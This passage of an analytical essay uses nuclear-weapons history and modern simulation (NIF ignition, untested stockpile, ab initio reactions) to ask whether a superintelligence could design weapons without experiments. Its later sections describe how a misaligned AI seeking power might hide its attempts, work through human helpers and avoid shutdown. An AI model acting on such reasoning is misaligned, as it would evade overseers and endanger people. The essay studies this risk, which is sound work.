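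The column on possibilities probably makes the physicists look more foresighted than they were. After a discovery, historians look for anyone who anticipated it, and in a field full of inventive people they usually find someone. Wheeler's list of dangers was meant to be long. When the reactor failed, people at first also suspected the cooling water, an unexpected chemical reaction and nitrogen from the air.

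Some correct answers were also accidents. Fermi measured carbon's neutron absorption in April 1940 and got 3.0 mb, very close to the modern value. Park and colleagues think experimental errors almost certainly produced this result, since he used impure commercial graphite. Shortly before his death in 1937, Ernest Rutherford speculated that tritium is hard to find in nature because it reacts so readily with other nuclei. It does react readily with deuterium, but it is rare because it decays.

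The explanations can change too. Until recently, a table like this would have listed graphite as a plain experimental blunder and lithium-7 as the cause of Bravo's yield. After the war, Heisenberg helped spread the story that Bothe had blundered, blaming air trapped between the graphite blocks. Park and colleagues calculate that even 1 percent of air would have more than doubled the absorption, which would have been obvious in the results.

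The cases aren't independent. Several rely on Bohr and Wheeler's paper, and the same few people keep reappearing. Ord warns that developing a major technology depends partly on chance and might not go the same way twice. He suggests treating the history of the bomb as a traveler's account of a nearby country rather than as a map.

He also points out that five countries attempted the project during the war, which makes it possible to partly correct for hindsight by comparing them. If one team worked something out and another with much the same information did not, the second probably had enough data. By this test, missing reasoning was common. American physicists went two years without considering a fast-neutron bomb, until the British told them about it. Soviet physicists considered only reactors in which the uranium was mixed evenly with the material that slows the neutrons, and wrongly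 concluded that natural uranium would never work. Fermi and Szilard had realized in July 1939 that an uneven arrangement could solve this problem.

The test gives a different result for plutonium-240's spontaneous fission rate, xenon-135's neutron absorption and the deuterium-tritium cross section, because no country's physicists are known to have predicted the size of any of them before measuring it. This is good evidence that the data were missing. It is weaker than it looks, because few teams outside the United States had any reason to attempt these predictions, and a superhuman analyst might see something that every human team missed.

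The Soviet project also shows how much it helps to know there is something to find. In 1943 its spies reported that the Americans and British were building reactors with natural uranium, and Soviet physicists found a workable arrangement almost immediately. Two years later the United States published an official history of the bomb project. The first release included a sentence about reactor poisoning, which censors removed from the second. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and inferred from the deletion that poisoning was important.

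## How far simulation replaces experiment today

In 1953 IBM delivered a computer to Los Alamos that could do about 16,000 additions a second. El Capitan, the supercomputer Livermore now uses, performs more than two quintillion operations a second, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Cracking the Fusion Code(s)* (2025). That is over a hundred trillion times as many. If the physicists of 1944 and 1954 mainly lacked computing power, physicists today should be able to calculate much of what their predecessors had to find out by experiment. Fusion research, nuclear weapons maintenance and the theory of light nuclei show how far this is true.

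### The laser that was supposed to ignite

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore fires 192 laser beams into a tiny metal cylinder. The hot cylinder gives off X-rays, which crush a capsule of deuterium and tritium inside the cylinder until the nuclei fuse. The goal is ignition, where fusion releases more energy than the laser light delivered. NIF is a good test of simulation because a weapons laboratory with some of the world's best computers planned its schedule around its codes' predictions.

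Livermore finished the laser in 2009 and tried to reach ignition by the end of September 2012. *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) summarized the views of outside scientists who had reviewed the work that May. The best codes had predicted that the designs would ignite, or at least that the fusing fuel would heat itself strongly, but neither happened. A government report to Congress that December, quoted in *Report defines new path for NIF* (2012), found that the fuel reached only half the pressure predicted to be necessary for ignition. Neutron yields were three to ten times too low even for strong self-heating.

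The reviewers blamed the simulations rather than the laser or the capsules, which were both excellent. They considered the gap between simulated and experimental results the most important problem to solve. Less of the laser's energy was reaching the capsule than the codes predicted, material from the capsule wall was mixing into the fuel too early, and the compression was lopsided.

Modelers had been adjusting the strength of the X-rays by up to 60 percent to make the codes match the measurements. Shortly before the review, a better equation of state for the capsule material reduced this correction to about 20 percent. Bates and Chadwick suspect that faulty equations of state also misled the designers of Bravo, and one is documented to have distorted a prediction at NIF.

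*Assessment of Inertial Confinement Fusion Targets* (2013), a National Research Council panel report, calls the simulation codes' treatment of how laser light interacts with hot gas "poorly validated" and judges ignition unlikely for several years. *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012*, written largely at Livermore, acknowledges that the campaign began without a full understanding of the physics or of all the materials.

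Computing was also a limit, though the main problem so far seems to be missing data. A thin membrane holds the capsule in place, and scientists had worried for years that it might spoil the implosion. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says that its codes could not check this in 2007, largely because the computers could not handle enough detail. By 2014 the computers could, and the simulations showed the membrane scarring the capsule. Designers changed how the membrane held the capsule, and performance improved as predicted.

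A later study by Clark and colleagues, which Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*, reproduce in part, shows how much the details mattered. It simulated a shot from March 2012 with different flaws included:

| What the simulation included | Neutrons produced | Compared with the measurement |
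|---|---|---|
| A perfectly even implosion | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ | 79 times too many |
| Uneven X-rays only | 3.9 × 10¹⁵ | 9 times |
| The membrane only | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ | 5 times |
| All the flaws, in two dimensions | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.6 times |
| All the flaws, in three dimensions | 6.0 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 times |
| Measured | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | |

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1997) had warned, long before the first shot, that codes could not yet handle the whole problem in three dimensions. But the table does not establish that a big enough computer would have been sufficient, because Clark's group knew the measured yield, and by then several years of experiments had shown which flaws to include. *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies* (Osolin, 2015) likewise attributes the improved agreement to effects researchers had identified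 since the campaign ended. In 2012 a designer with unlimited computing power would still have had a long list of possible flaws and an incorrect equation of state.

Explaining past shots did not make the next success easy to predict. The American Institute of Physics quotes a May 2016 government report that still treated ignition at NIF as a question of "if", not "when". Over the following years, the designers learned from each series of shots and changed the capsule's material and size and the timing of the laser pulse. In August 2021 a shot released 1.35 megajoules (MJ), about 70 percent of the energy the laser delivered. On 5 December 2022 the laser delivered 2.05 MJ and fusion released 3.15 MJ.

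### Forecasting the successful shot

A few days before that shot, a Livermore team told the laboratory's leaders that the chance of ignition was slightly better than even. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* gives the figure as 50.2 percent, compared with 17.3 percent for the August 2021 design.

The forecast combined simulations with the results of earlier shots. After August 2021, Livermore had repeated the record shot several times, and the yields varied widely because no two capsules or laser pulses are identical. To find out what had gone wrong in each, the team used eight numbers to describe possible faults, such as uneven X-rays, mixing and bad timing, and searched for the values that would reproduce the measurements.

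Such a search takes about a million trial calculations, far too many for the full code. Kustowski and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on about 30,000 simulations as a fast substitute. The search produced a statistical description of the faults that tend to occur at NIF. They then ran a few dozen simulations of the new design, retrained the network on these, and calculated how the new design would perform with the same range of faults.

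In their 2023 talk, Kustowski and colleagues gave the new design a 48 percent probability of success and the old one 7 percent. When the team published the method in *Science* in 2025, the probability for the new design was 74 percent. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* reports that figure and says that changes to the model's physics raised its estimate from 50 to 70 percent. The figure of about 50 percent is the real forecast. The team calculated the higher one after it knew the outcome, so even if the changes were sensible, it is weaker evidence that the method can predict.

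A single success is also weak evidence for a forecast of 50 percent. Someone who thought the new design was no better than the old one would have forecast 17 percent, so the success favors the Livermore forecast by a factor of about three, or 1.5 bits in Yudkowsky's terms. Kelli Humbird, a member of the Livermore team, said after this first success that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model". The predicted yield is somewhat better evidence, because the team expected two to three times the 2021 record and the result was 2.3 times. Kustowski and colleagues say that later shots with the same laser energy also agreed with the model.

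Livermore's codes did much better in 2022 than in 2012 partly because the extrapolation was smaller. NIF's laser had more than 15 times the energy of Nova, the Livermore laser on which scientists had tested many of their ideas. Between August 2021 and December 2022, the laser energy rose by only about 8 percent and the capsule became slightly thicker. *Data-driven Prediction of Scaling and Ignition of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments* (Gaffney, Humbird and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure as tuning a simulation to existing shots and then applying it to the next. This works well when the changes between shots are small.

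Two Livermore codes made one successful prediction that went beyond earlier shots. An igniting capsule explodes into the material around it and reheats the metal cylinder. The codes predicted this reheating in detail, and the igniting shot showed it clearly. But Humbird told Gizmodo that simulations alone can't reliably predict all the physics of a shot. Programmers have to simplify the codes to make them run at all, and even then a simulation can take days.

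### Weapons that nobody tests

The United States last exploded a nuclear device on 23 September 1992, the last of 1,054 tests by the official count. Since then its weapons laboratories have had to judge every year whether aging weapons would still work. They rely heavily on simulation, but the simulations depend on data from those tests.

A weapons physicist can simulate an old device with a modern code and compare the result with the yield and other measurements from its test. Where the physics is uncertain, the code contains adjustable numbers, and the physicist looks for values that reproduce many tests at once. The laboratories then use the code to assess a weapon whose materials have aged or whose parts have changed. They compare the weapon's margin, meaning how far it is from failing, with the uncertainty in the calculation. As long as the margin is comfortably larger, they don't need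 an exact prediction.

New experiments supply some of the inputs to simulations. Scientists use NIF and other machines to measure how materials behave at very high pressures and how radiation passes through them. In Nevada, they compress plutonium with explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Each of these experiments tests only part of a weapon's physics.

In 2012 officials had to explain why the National Ignition Facility's (NIF) failure to achieve ignition did not cast doubt on the arsenal. Christopher Deeney, of the agency that runs the weapons laboratories, admitted in Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* (2012) that NIF would have achieved ignition by then if the fusion codes had been accurate. He argued that the weapon codes were different because the laboratories could tie them to many past nuclear tests. The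 comparison is informative because the two kinds of code share much of their physics and come from the same institutions.

The argument is reasonable, but nobody has checked it with a full-scale test. The laboratories have not run one since 1992, so their confidence in the weapons is itself a prediction. The December 2012 report to Congress also acknowledged that if failure to ignite kept scientists from studying fusion burn in the laboratory, some analyses of aging and of possible changes to warheads might be more uncertain.

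Agreement with old tests can also hide a mistake. For decades the energy in some test data did not seem to balance, and weapons physicists adjusted their codes to compensate. The Livermore physicist Omar Hurricane explained the anomaly only around 2010. Because nobody knows what physical effect such an adjustment represents, it can work well for devices similar to those tested but fail for a different one.

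Official reviewers have been much more confident in old designs than in new ones. In 2009 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, concluded that the laboratories could extend the lives of existing warheads for decades by methods like those already in use. Two years earlier it had reviewed a proposed replacement warhead that the laboratories hoped to introduce without a nuclear test. The government had chosen Livermore's version largely because it was more closely tied to past tests. Even so, JASON found that certification was "not yet assured" and asked for more experiments and analysis of how the warhead might fail. Congress later stopped funding the warhead.

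The same caution applies to the W93, a newer American warhead program. Officials say it will not need an explosive test because its nuclear design will draw on designs already tested. Although the laboratories have the best weapon codes in the world and more than a thousand tests to check them against, they prefer not to go far beyond what they have tested.

### Reactions calculated from basic forces

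For the lightest nuclei, theory has come much closer to replacing measurement. Physicists can now calculate how two small nuclei react, starting from the forces between individual protons and neutrons. They call these calculations *ab initio* ("from the beginning"), although they still rely on experiments to determine the forces.

In principle those forces follow from the theory of quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons, but nobody can yet derive them accurately enough. Instead, physicists write down every form of force that the theory allows, in order of importance, and leave the strength of each as an unknown number. They fit a couple of dozen of these numbers to measurements of how protons and neutrons scatter off one another. They usually fit two more, for the forces that act among three particles at once, to properties of tritium and other very light nuclei.

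In 2019 Guillaume Hupin, Sofia Quaglioni and Petr Navrátil used this method to calculate the fusion of deuterium and tritium. This reaction is a severe test because of the coincidence in helium-5 that makes it so fast. The calculation reproduced the measured cross section well, but only after they had shifted the resonance by a few thousandths of an MeV to match experiment. They then calculated how the reaction would change if the spins of the nuclei were aligned, which few experiments have measured.

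That is a remarkable advance, although it came more than 70 years after the measurements at Los Alamos. The theorists made a final correction using the known position of the resonance, which a theorist without measurements could not have done. But the correction was so small that even the uncorrected calculation would have shown that the two nuclei fuse very readily. A theorist with today's methods and no measurements of the reaction could therefore have foreseen both the possibility and the approximate size.

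Calculation can also do better than the available measurements. In the early universe, helium-4 and deuterium occasionally combined to form lithium-6. This reaction is so rare at the relevant energies that experimenters struggle to measure it. In 2022 Chloë Hebborn and colleagues calculated the rate and reduced its uncertainty by an average factor of seven. They could check their method on collisions between the same two nuclei, which are much easier to measure. They also corrected the calculation to match the known energy of lithium-6.

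The lithium-7 reaction that made tritium in Bravo is harder to calculate. It involves eight particles, compared with five in deuterium-tritium fusion, and its three separate products complicate the mathematics considerably. Physicists still take the cross section mainly from measurements. A good calculation may come soon, but Wyman's experiment with a few capsules of lithium would still be easier.

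### The cost of an exact answer

The number of particles matters so much because quantum mechanics describes them all with one shared state, called the wave function, which assigns a value to every possible arrangement of the particles. Unlike planets, the particles don't each have a definite position that a computer can store separately.

In 2023, titotal based a second argument about the limits of superintelligence on this. An AI could look up the laws of physics, but it would still have to solve the equations in a reasonable time. If a computer divides space into K points along each of its three dimensions, the wave function of N particles needs K^(3N) values. With only ten points per dimension, titotal's example of a salt crystal with 28 electrons needs 10⁸⁴ values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

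The same arithmetic, ignoring spin, gives 10¹⁵ values for the five particles in deuterium-tritium fusion, 10²⁴ for a neutron striking lithium-7, and 10⁷²⁰ for plutonium-240. Although real calculations use much cleverer methods than a grid, these figures give some idea of why physicists can calculate deuterium-tritium fusion from basic forces but not plutonium fission.

Physicists get around this by approximating, and titotal describes the price. His example is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, which determines such things as the color of an LED. A popular quick method often gets it wrong by a factor of two. A more accurate one can still be off by 8 percent for something as simple as diamond, and its cost rises faster with the number of electrons. If the quick method takes a minute for 100 electrons, the costs grow roughly as follows:

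| Electrons | Quick method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 16 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Readers objected that people had once made similar arguments about protein folding, before AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes without solving the underlying equations. They added that a problem can be intractable in general but easy in the particular case that matters, and that a chess player can win without playing perfectly. In reply, titotal accepted that machine learning might help but saw no reason to expect the same success on every problem. He also thought that a network trained on approximate calculations would only reproduce their errors more quickly.

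Results from 2025 support both sides. Meta and its partners released more than 100 million calculations on molecules, made with the quick, approximate method. Networks trained on them are thousands of times faster than that method but, as titotal expected, reproduce its errors. Microsoft researchers, however, trained a network called Skala on much more accurate calculations, which are practical only for small molecules. Skala replaces the part of the quick method that physicists had always had to approximate. Its typical error in predicting the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms is below chemists' usual target, and it needs about as much computation as the quick method.

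Learned approximations have therefore improved accuracy as well as speed, which titotal had doubted. They could do so because they had reliable answers to learn from. AlphaFold learned from measured protein structures, Skala from computationally demanding calculations, and the NIF model from earlier shots. No such calculations exist for the fission of heavy nuclei, so measurements would have to supply most of the examples.

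The mathematical argument also proves less than it seems to, because it concerns exact answers and an approximate one can be enough. Los Alamos, for example, did not need the fission rate of plutonium-240 to within 1 percent. But a better approximation can't correct a wrong description of the thing being simulated. Even an exact solution for a perfect fusion capsule would badly mispredict the behavior of a real one, which has a membrane and a rough surface.

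### When to believe a simulation

A simulation is most trustworthy when physicists know the equations, have measured the inputs and have checked the method on similar cases. Strength in one area can partly make up for weakness in another. Physicists can calculate light-nucleus reactions that are hard to measure, since they understand the equations well and there are few unknown numbers. Weapon codes contain cruder physics, but the laboratories can check them against many similar devices.

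Similarity is the hardest of the three to judge in advance. According to the 1997 review, Nova data on the motion of the cylinder's wall, an important effect, were consistent with the design for NIF but were not enough to determine whether that motion would cause problems there. An analyst can measure the increase in laser energy, but not how close the new experiment is to a point where some neglected effect becomes dominant.

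By these standards, more computing power would have helped little in 1944. The theory of fission was rough, physicists had few measurements to check it against, and even today's versions predict half-lives poorly.

Computing may have been a more serious limit in 1954, when designers had to simplify their calculations drastically. The modern recalculation of Bravo can't show how serious, because today's codes also contain what physicists learned from decades of later tests and experiments. A fairer trial would give a modern computer only the equations of state, cross sections and test results available in February 1954. A result close to the actual yield of 15 megatons would mean the designers had mainly lacked computing power, while the six megatons they predicted would mean they had lacked data.

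## What the history implies for weapon design by a superintelligence

The Los Alamos physicists used laboratories constantly, but some people worry that a superintelligence would not need any. In the strongest version of this view, it could use existing data alone to design a kind of weapon nobody has built, and the weapon would work the first time. Controls on laboratories and test sites would then miss the most dangerous step, which would happen inside a data center. The remaining chance to intervene would come when someone tried to build the weapon.

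### Whether weapon design resembles chess

*If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that a superintelligence in conflict with humanity would win as easily as modern chess programs beat the best human players. Someone watching such a game can't predict the program's moves but can be almost certain who will win. By the same logic, people shouldn't feel safe just because they can't think of a weapon that a superintelligence might design. Yudkowsky's older essays add that humans extract only a small part of what their data imply, so a better mind could go much further with the same evidence. The argument allows for experiments, which an AI might run itself or persuade people to run.

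The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes the analogy in slides on *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay he wrote with Sayash Kapoor. He thinks different things limit human ability in different tasks. Chess players can't compute enough, so a machine that computes more will beat them, whereas medical researchers lack knowledge. He concludes that "most tasks aren't like chess".

A weapon designer who simulates a device a million times learns only what follows from the equations and numbers in the simulation, including the wrong ones. Chess players, by contrast, never lack data, because the rules are short and complete and both players can see every piece. A chess program can play millions of games against itself, and every result is correct.

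The danger could still be real even if Narayanan is right about most tasks. An AI looking for a weapon could choose which problem to work on, and it would need only one whose answer follows from what people already know. Whether such a problem exists is an open question, and general arguments about intelligence don't settle it. A Lawfare article on Yudkowsky and Soares's book similarly says they leave open whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

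*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, accepts that organizations adopt AI slowly where safety is critical, but argues that the two understate AI's likely impact. Slow adoption is less reassuring for weapons than for medicine, because the regulators and lawsuits that make hospitals cautious about new technology would hardly slow down someone planning an attack.

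Mathematics is the field of research that most resembles chess, and AI transformed it in 2026. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists results from ten days in November, including a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. The proof required no measurements. Generations of excellent mathematicians had lacked only the reasoning, which shows how much can follow from what people already accept.

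The same list includes a candidate theory of quantum gravity. A computer can check the Riemann proof line by line, but a theory of gravity also has to describe the real world, and no proof checker can confirm that it does. Some of the other November proofs show that, for certain mathematical quantities, the number of additions and multiplications needed for an exact answer grows extremely fast with the size of the problem, whatever method is used. A superintelligence could not get around this limit either, though it could look for good approximations.

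### What an AI would still need

The plutonium-240 problem came mainly from missing data. An AI in the same position would also need measurements, but it could make them with small samples. Segrè's chambers held less than a milligram of plutonium, and the pieces of lithium in Wyman's experiment each weighed about as much as two or three grains of rice.

An AI could also reduce the number of measurements by working out which ones matter. The usual method is to vary each uncertain quantity over its plausible range and see whether the design still works. If it does across the whole range, that quantity doesn't need to be measured more precisely. Seaborg did a simple version of this when he estimated how much plutonium-240 would be worrying. The method depends on knowing the plausible range, which people often make too narrow, as Wheeler did for neutron absorbers at Hanford.

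Other surprises came from missing reasoning, and these better support the idea of designing without experiments. Frisch and Peierls knew an article that already contained the clues to uranium-235's fast fission cross section. By the end of 1953, Los Alamos could have estimated lithium-7's tritium production from one of its own reports and some published energy levels. If modern science is full of such cases, an AI could discover a great deal just by reading.

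Nielsen (2025) points out in *ASI existential risk* that outstanding scientists spend much of their time combining published results, in answer to the objection that an AI would "merely" do this. He accepts that physics, chemistry and computation would limit even a superintelligence.

An AI that read all the published research would also read its mistakes. It might check thousands of papers for flaws like the one in Frye's measurement of tritium from lithium-7, which a careful reader could have spotted. It would be less likely to catch errors that left no sign in the papers, such as the boron that escaped when Bothe tested his graphite.

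If Bates and Chadwick are right, Bravo's yield may have surprised the designers because their models were wrong in a way they didn't suspect. Small experiments are less useful against this kind of error because nobody knows which ones to run. An AI facing such errors would need tests close to the real thing, or margins wide enough to cover errors it hadn't identified.

A better reasoner would presumably make fewer unsuspected errors, and existing data sometimes contain signs of such errors. One sign was the energy imbalance in American test data, which Hurricane eventually explained. But those data came from full-scale tests, and a designer working on an entirely new kind of weapon would have no such tests to draw on.

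### How much experiment is too much

People who say an AI could design a weapon "without experiments" may mean several things, and the nuclear record supports some of these claims much better than others.

| Claim | What the AI would do without | Nearest historical case |
|---|---|---|
| No experiments | Any new measurement | The calculation that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere |
| Few experiments | Everything except a few well-chosen measurements | Wyman's lithium capsules |
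| No full-scale test | The detonation of a complete device | The uranium bomb used on Hiroshima |
| Experiments nobody notices | Anything that would alert outsiders | Segrè's fission counts, apart from the reactor that made his sample |

Humans have already designed a new weapon without a full-scale test. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima worked, although Los Alamos had never detonated a complete one. The laboratory did test the more difficult plutonium bomb, in July 1945, and it also worked on the first attempt. The physicists had very little computing power by modern standards, so it would be strange to assume that a superintelligence could not do the same.

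But they had spent more than two years measuring cross sections, counting neutrons and testing components. Their success is good evidence that a designer can skip the final test of a simple enough device, but almost none that the designer can skip the measurements too.

How easily outsiders would notice an experiment depends on the materials and equipment it needs as well as its size. Segrè's sample was tiny, but it came from a reactor that took a large wartime organization to build. Wyman's capsules needed a source of 14 MeV neutrons, which needed tritium. Governments could therefore detect or prevent many small experiments by controlling such materials and equipment. This works less well in fields where the equipment is common and has many innocent uses.

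An AI might not need its own laboratory. Scientists publish new measurements every day for their own reasons, and one of these might supply the missing number. Relying on published measurements would be slow and unreliable if the AI needed one particular quantity, but it would work better if the AI was willing to pursue whichever project the new data made possible.

For some weapons, design is not the main obstacle. Nielsen describes how remarks by the American weapons designer Ted Taylor, published in a book by John McPhee, led at least two people to draw up plausible plans for homemade nuclear bombs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, and Nielsen suggests this may be because fissile material is hard to get. If so, the marginal return to more intelligence, in Amodei's terms, would be low. An AI that produced a better design would not remove that difficulty unless it also found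 an easier way to make the material.

### Designing around the unknown

A designer who can't determine a quantity can sometimes make its exact value irrelevant, for example by calculating a limit on it. Teller and his colleagues did this when they showed that a bomb could not ignite the air.

Limits are less useful to someone who wants an explosion. A single obstacle that can't be overcome proves that a design will fail, but the designer can prove that it will work only by showing that every step succeeds, including the steps where something unexpected could go wrong. A superintelligence could therefore use limits to rule out bad designs quickly, but would find it harder to guarantee a good one.

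Choosing a simple design helps because it leaves fewer things to be wrong about. Suppose that a design depends on a number of independent assumptions, and that each has the same chance of being right:

| Number of assumptions | Chance that each is right | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% |
| 20 | 95% | 36% |
| 20 | 99.5% | 90% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 61% |

An AI could improve its chances by reasoning more accurately about each assumption or by finding a design that needs fewer of them. Oppenheimer preferred the gun design in 1943 because it needed fewer assumptions. It was a good choice for uranium, but it was unworkable for plutonium, despite being simple in other respects, because one assumption it depended on turned out to be false.

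Spare capacity can compensate for an error that no one identified in advance. The extra fuel channels at Hanford compensated for xenon poisoning, but only because the xenon's effect was limited. Extra capacity would not fix a device that depends on an effect that doesn't occur.

Redundancy means trying several designs in the hope that one will work. If each has a probability p of working, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one of n designs works is

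1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten designs each have a 30 percent chance of working and fail independently, the chance that at least one works is about 97 percent. But designs from a single AI would probably share some mistakes. If there is a 20 percent chance that all of them share a fatal mistake, the chance of success can't exceed 80 percent, however many more designs the AI adds. A shared mistake may also explain why the Bravo and Union tests in 1954 both yielded about twice as much as forecast, even though they used different lithium fuels.

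These methods can also be expensive. Los Alamos could pursue both the gun and implosion designs because it had the resources of a wartime government. An AI working in secret through a few human helpers might have enough materials to build only one of the ten designs it thought of.

### Who can afford a failure

A state usually wants weapons that work on command, release roughly the expected energy and don't harm its own people. Bravo released more energy than expected, with terrible consequences for the islanders and the crew of the *Lucky Dragon*. An attacker who didn't care about bystanders would not have considered the extra yield a failure. They might also accept a weapon that probably won't work, particularly if trying again is easy.

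Nielsen's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders turned in the early 1990s from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it. It had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific expertise, and developed chemical and biological weapons. Nielsen says the cult's several attempted attacks all had limited success, though they killed dozens of people and affected thousands.

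Some attackers, like Aum, will keep going after failures, which lowers the standard an AI adviser would have to meet. A design with a one-in-five chance of working would be useless to most armies but could appeal to such a group. The cult's record also shows how much can go wrong between having a dangerous substance and using it effectively, even for people who can practice. Better advice might have removed some of those problems. Nielsen fears that superintelligence will "greatly increase the supply of apocalyptic competence".

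An AI trying to take power from humanity would be in a different position from its users. If its first attempt failed visibly, people might try to shut it down, so it would have a strong reason to wait until it was confident of success. In this it would resemble a cautious state more than a cult, and experiments would be especially valuable to it. Nielsen doubts that people could simply switch off systems that much of society had come to depend on. If he is right, the AI could survive some failures and learn from them. An AI that people could still stop would therefore have the greatest need for a weapon that worked the first time.

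### Fields with more data and cheaper experiments

Nuclear weapons are an unusual case to generalize from. The basic laws are well known and fairly few quantities matter, but the materials are rare, much of the data is secret, and a full-scale test is hard to hide. In biology and chemistry, an AI would have a vast public literature and many experiments cost little, but the systems are much harder to calculate from basic laws.

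As more data becomes public, it is more likely to support useful inferences that nobody has drawn yet. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives an example from medicine. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of bacteria spreads antibiotic resistance. Before they published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI system for generating hypotheses. Within two days it returned five possible explanations and listed the team's own first.

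Published work must already have contained enough to suggest the answer, or at least to make it a good guess. Penadés's group had published a related finding in 2023, so part of the idea was in print. Even so, the AI singled out the right explanation much faster than the humans had. But it could not show that this explanation was right and the other four were wrong, which the team knew from years of laboratory work.

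In another case, Gary Peltz at Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two candidates and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on living human liver cells, neither of his worked, but two of the AI's did. The result is impressive, although Google DeepMind makes the system and naturally reports its successes. Testing was still needed to find out which of the AI's three choices didn't work.

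Surveys suggest this pattern is now common. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues found in *AI in Science* (2026) that AI saves scientists nearly seven hours a week on average, but that bottlenecks are moving toward physical experiments and checking. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41 percent of the 637 scientists in the survey said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research.

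The survey supports Kelly's old complaint that thinking about nature is no substitute for examining it, but it is weaker evidence about superintelligence. The researchers recruited people through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. A growing backlog may also reflect the quality of today's hypotheses. If an AI proposes a hundred ideas and three are right, scientists have a lot to test, but a much better AI might propose only four and leave them far less testing to do.

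In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the biologist Blekhman calculates that if reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5 percent of a project, making them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5 percent. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the rest of the project stays the same. An AI that chose experiments well enough to halve their number would save far more time than one that only read faster. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) find in *Science at the Frontier* that scientists who use ChatGPT mostly use it for reading and writing, so much of its current benefit is probably of the smaller kind.

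Experiments are getting faster in some fields. Blekhman describes a company, Capable, which says its laboratory can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Most of the work went into synthesis, quality control and testing rather than the AI that designs the drugs. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Google DeepMind adds that cells take time to grow, no matter how fast the robots are.

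Whether an AI could design a weapon without experiments matters less where experiments are quick and cheap, because it would have little reason to avoid them. Safety would then depend more on who can get access to laboratories and whether anyone checks what they are doing. The nuclear surprises are most relevant to weapons that, like nuclear ones, involve scarce materials and conditions that are hard to reproduce on a small scale. We can't infer from them that a biological or chemical weapon would be equally hard to develop.

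### Testing an AI on the past

Training an AI only on old data would test more directly how much it can infer from that data. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on reporting in *Nature*, describes several tests of this kind. The models have mostly failed so far.

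The researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He described physical effects to it, such as light knocking electrons out of metal, and hoped it would come up with quantum mechanics and relativity. It once produced the idea that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the modern concept of photons. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator, which is a large hint toward general relativity. The model mostly failed, and more often than not it just imitated the language of old texts.

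However, the model was very small. *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* reports that it had 3.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a language model, and estimates that even GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, had over a trillion. Most physicists of 1900 didn't think of relativity either, so a weak model's failure is little evidence about what could be inferred from the data of the time.

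Larger models need more text, and the supply from before 1911 is limited. *Introducing talkie* (2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931. Its makers believe it is the largest of its kind. They have also found it hard to keep later knowledge out, because archives contain wrong dates and scanning errors. Zhang reports that their model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. If such a model rediscovered something, its makers would have to rule out that the answer was in its training text.

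Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks the problem is more fundamental than size. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues that language models can find patterns in many examples and derive conclusions from premises, but can't invent the new premises that a theory like general relativity requires. Recent mathematics casts some doubt on this. In May 2026, an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, and the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called the result a real conceptual advance that introduced some new, small-scale abstractions. He also said that it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, which is less than Einstein did.

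Even if Zahavy is right, his argument gives little reassurance about weapons based on known science. Anticipating the plutonium-240 and lithium-7 surprises didn't require a new theory of nature. An analyst needed to apply existing theory to the right nucleus and have the right number. General relativity is therefore a poor model for the nuclear surprises, because Einstein was looking for the form of a law, while Los Alamos mostly needed numerical values.

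A study by researchers at Harvard and MIT, including Mullainathan, is more relevant to the danger of unsuspected errors. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* explains that they trained a model to predict the orbits of planets and found that it had not learned the law behind them. According to Zhang, its predictions implied a different, incorrect law of gravity for each planetary system. A weapon designer using such a model could get good results on familiar cases and have no warning that the next one would fail. But the model had learned only from orbits, and a superintelligence would know Newton's law from the start.

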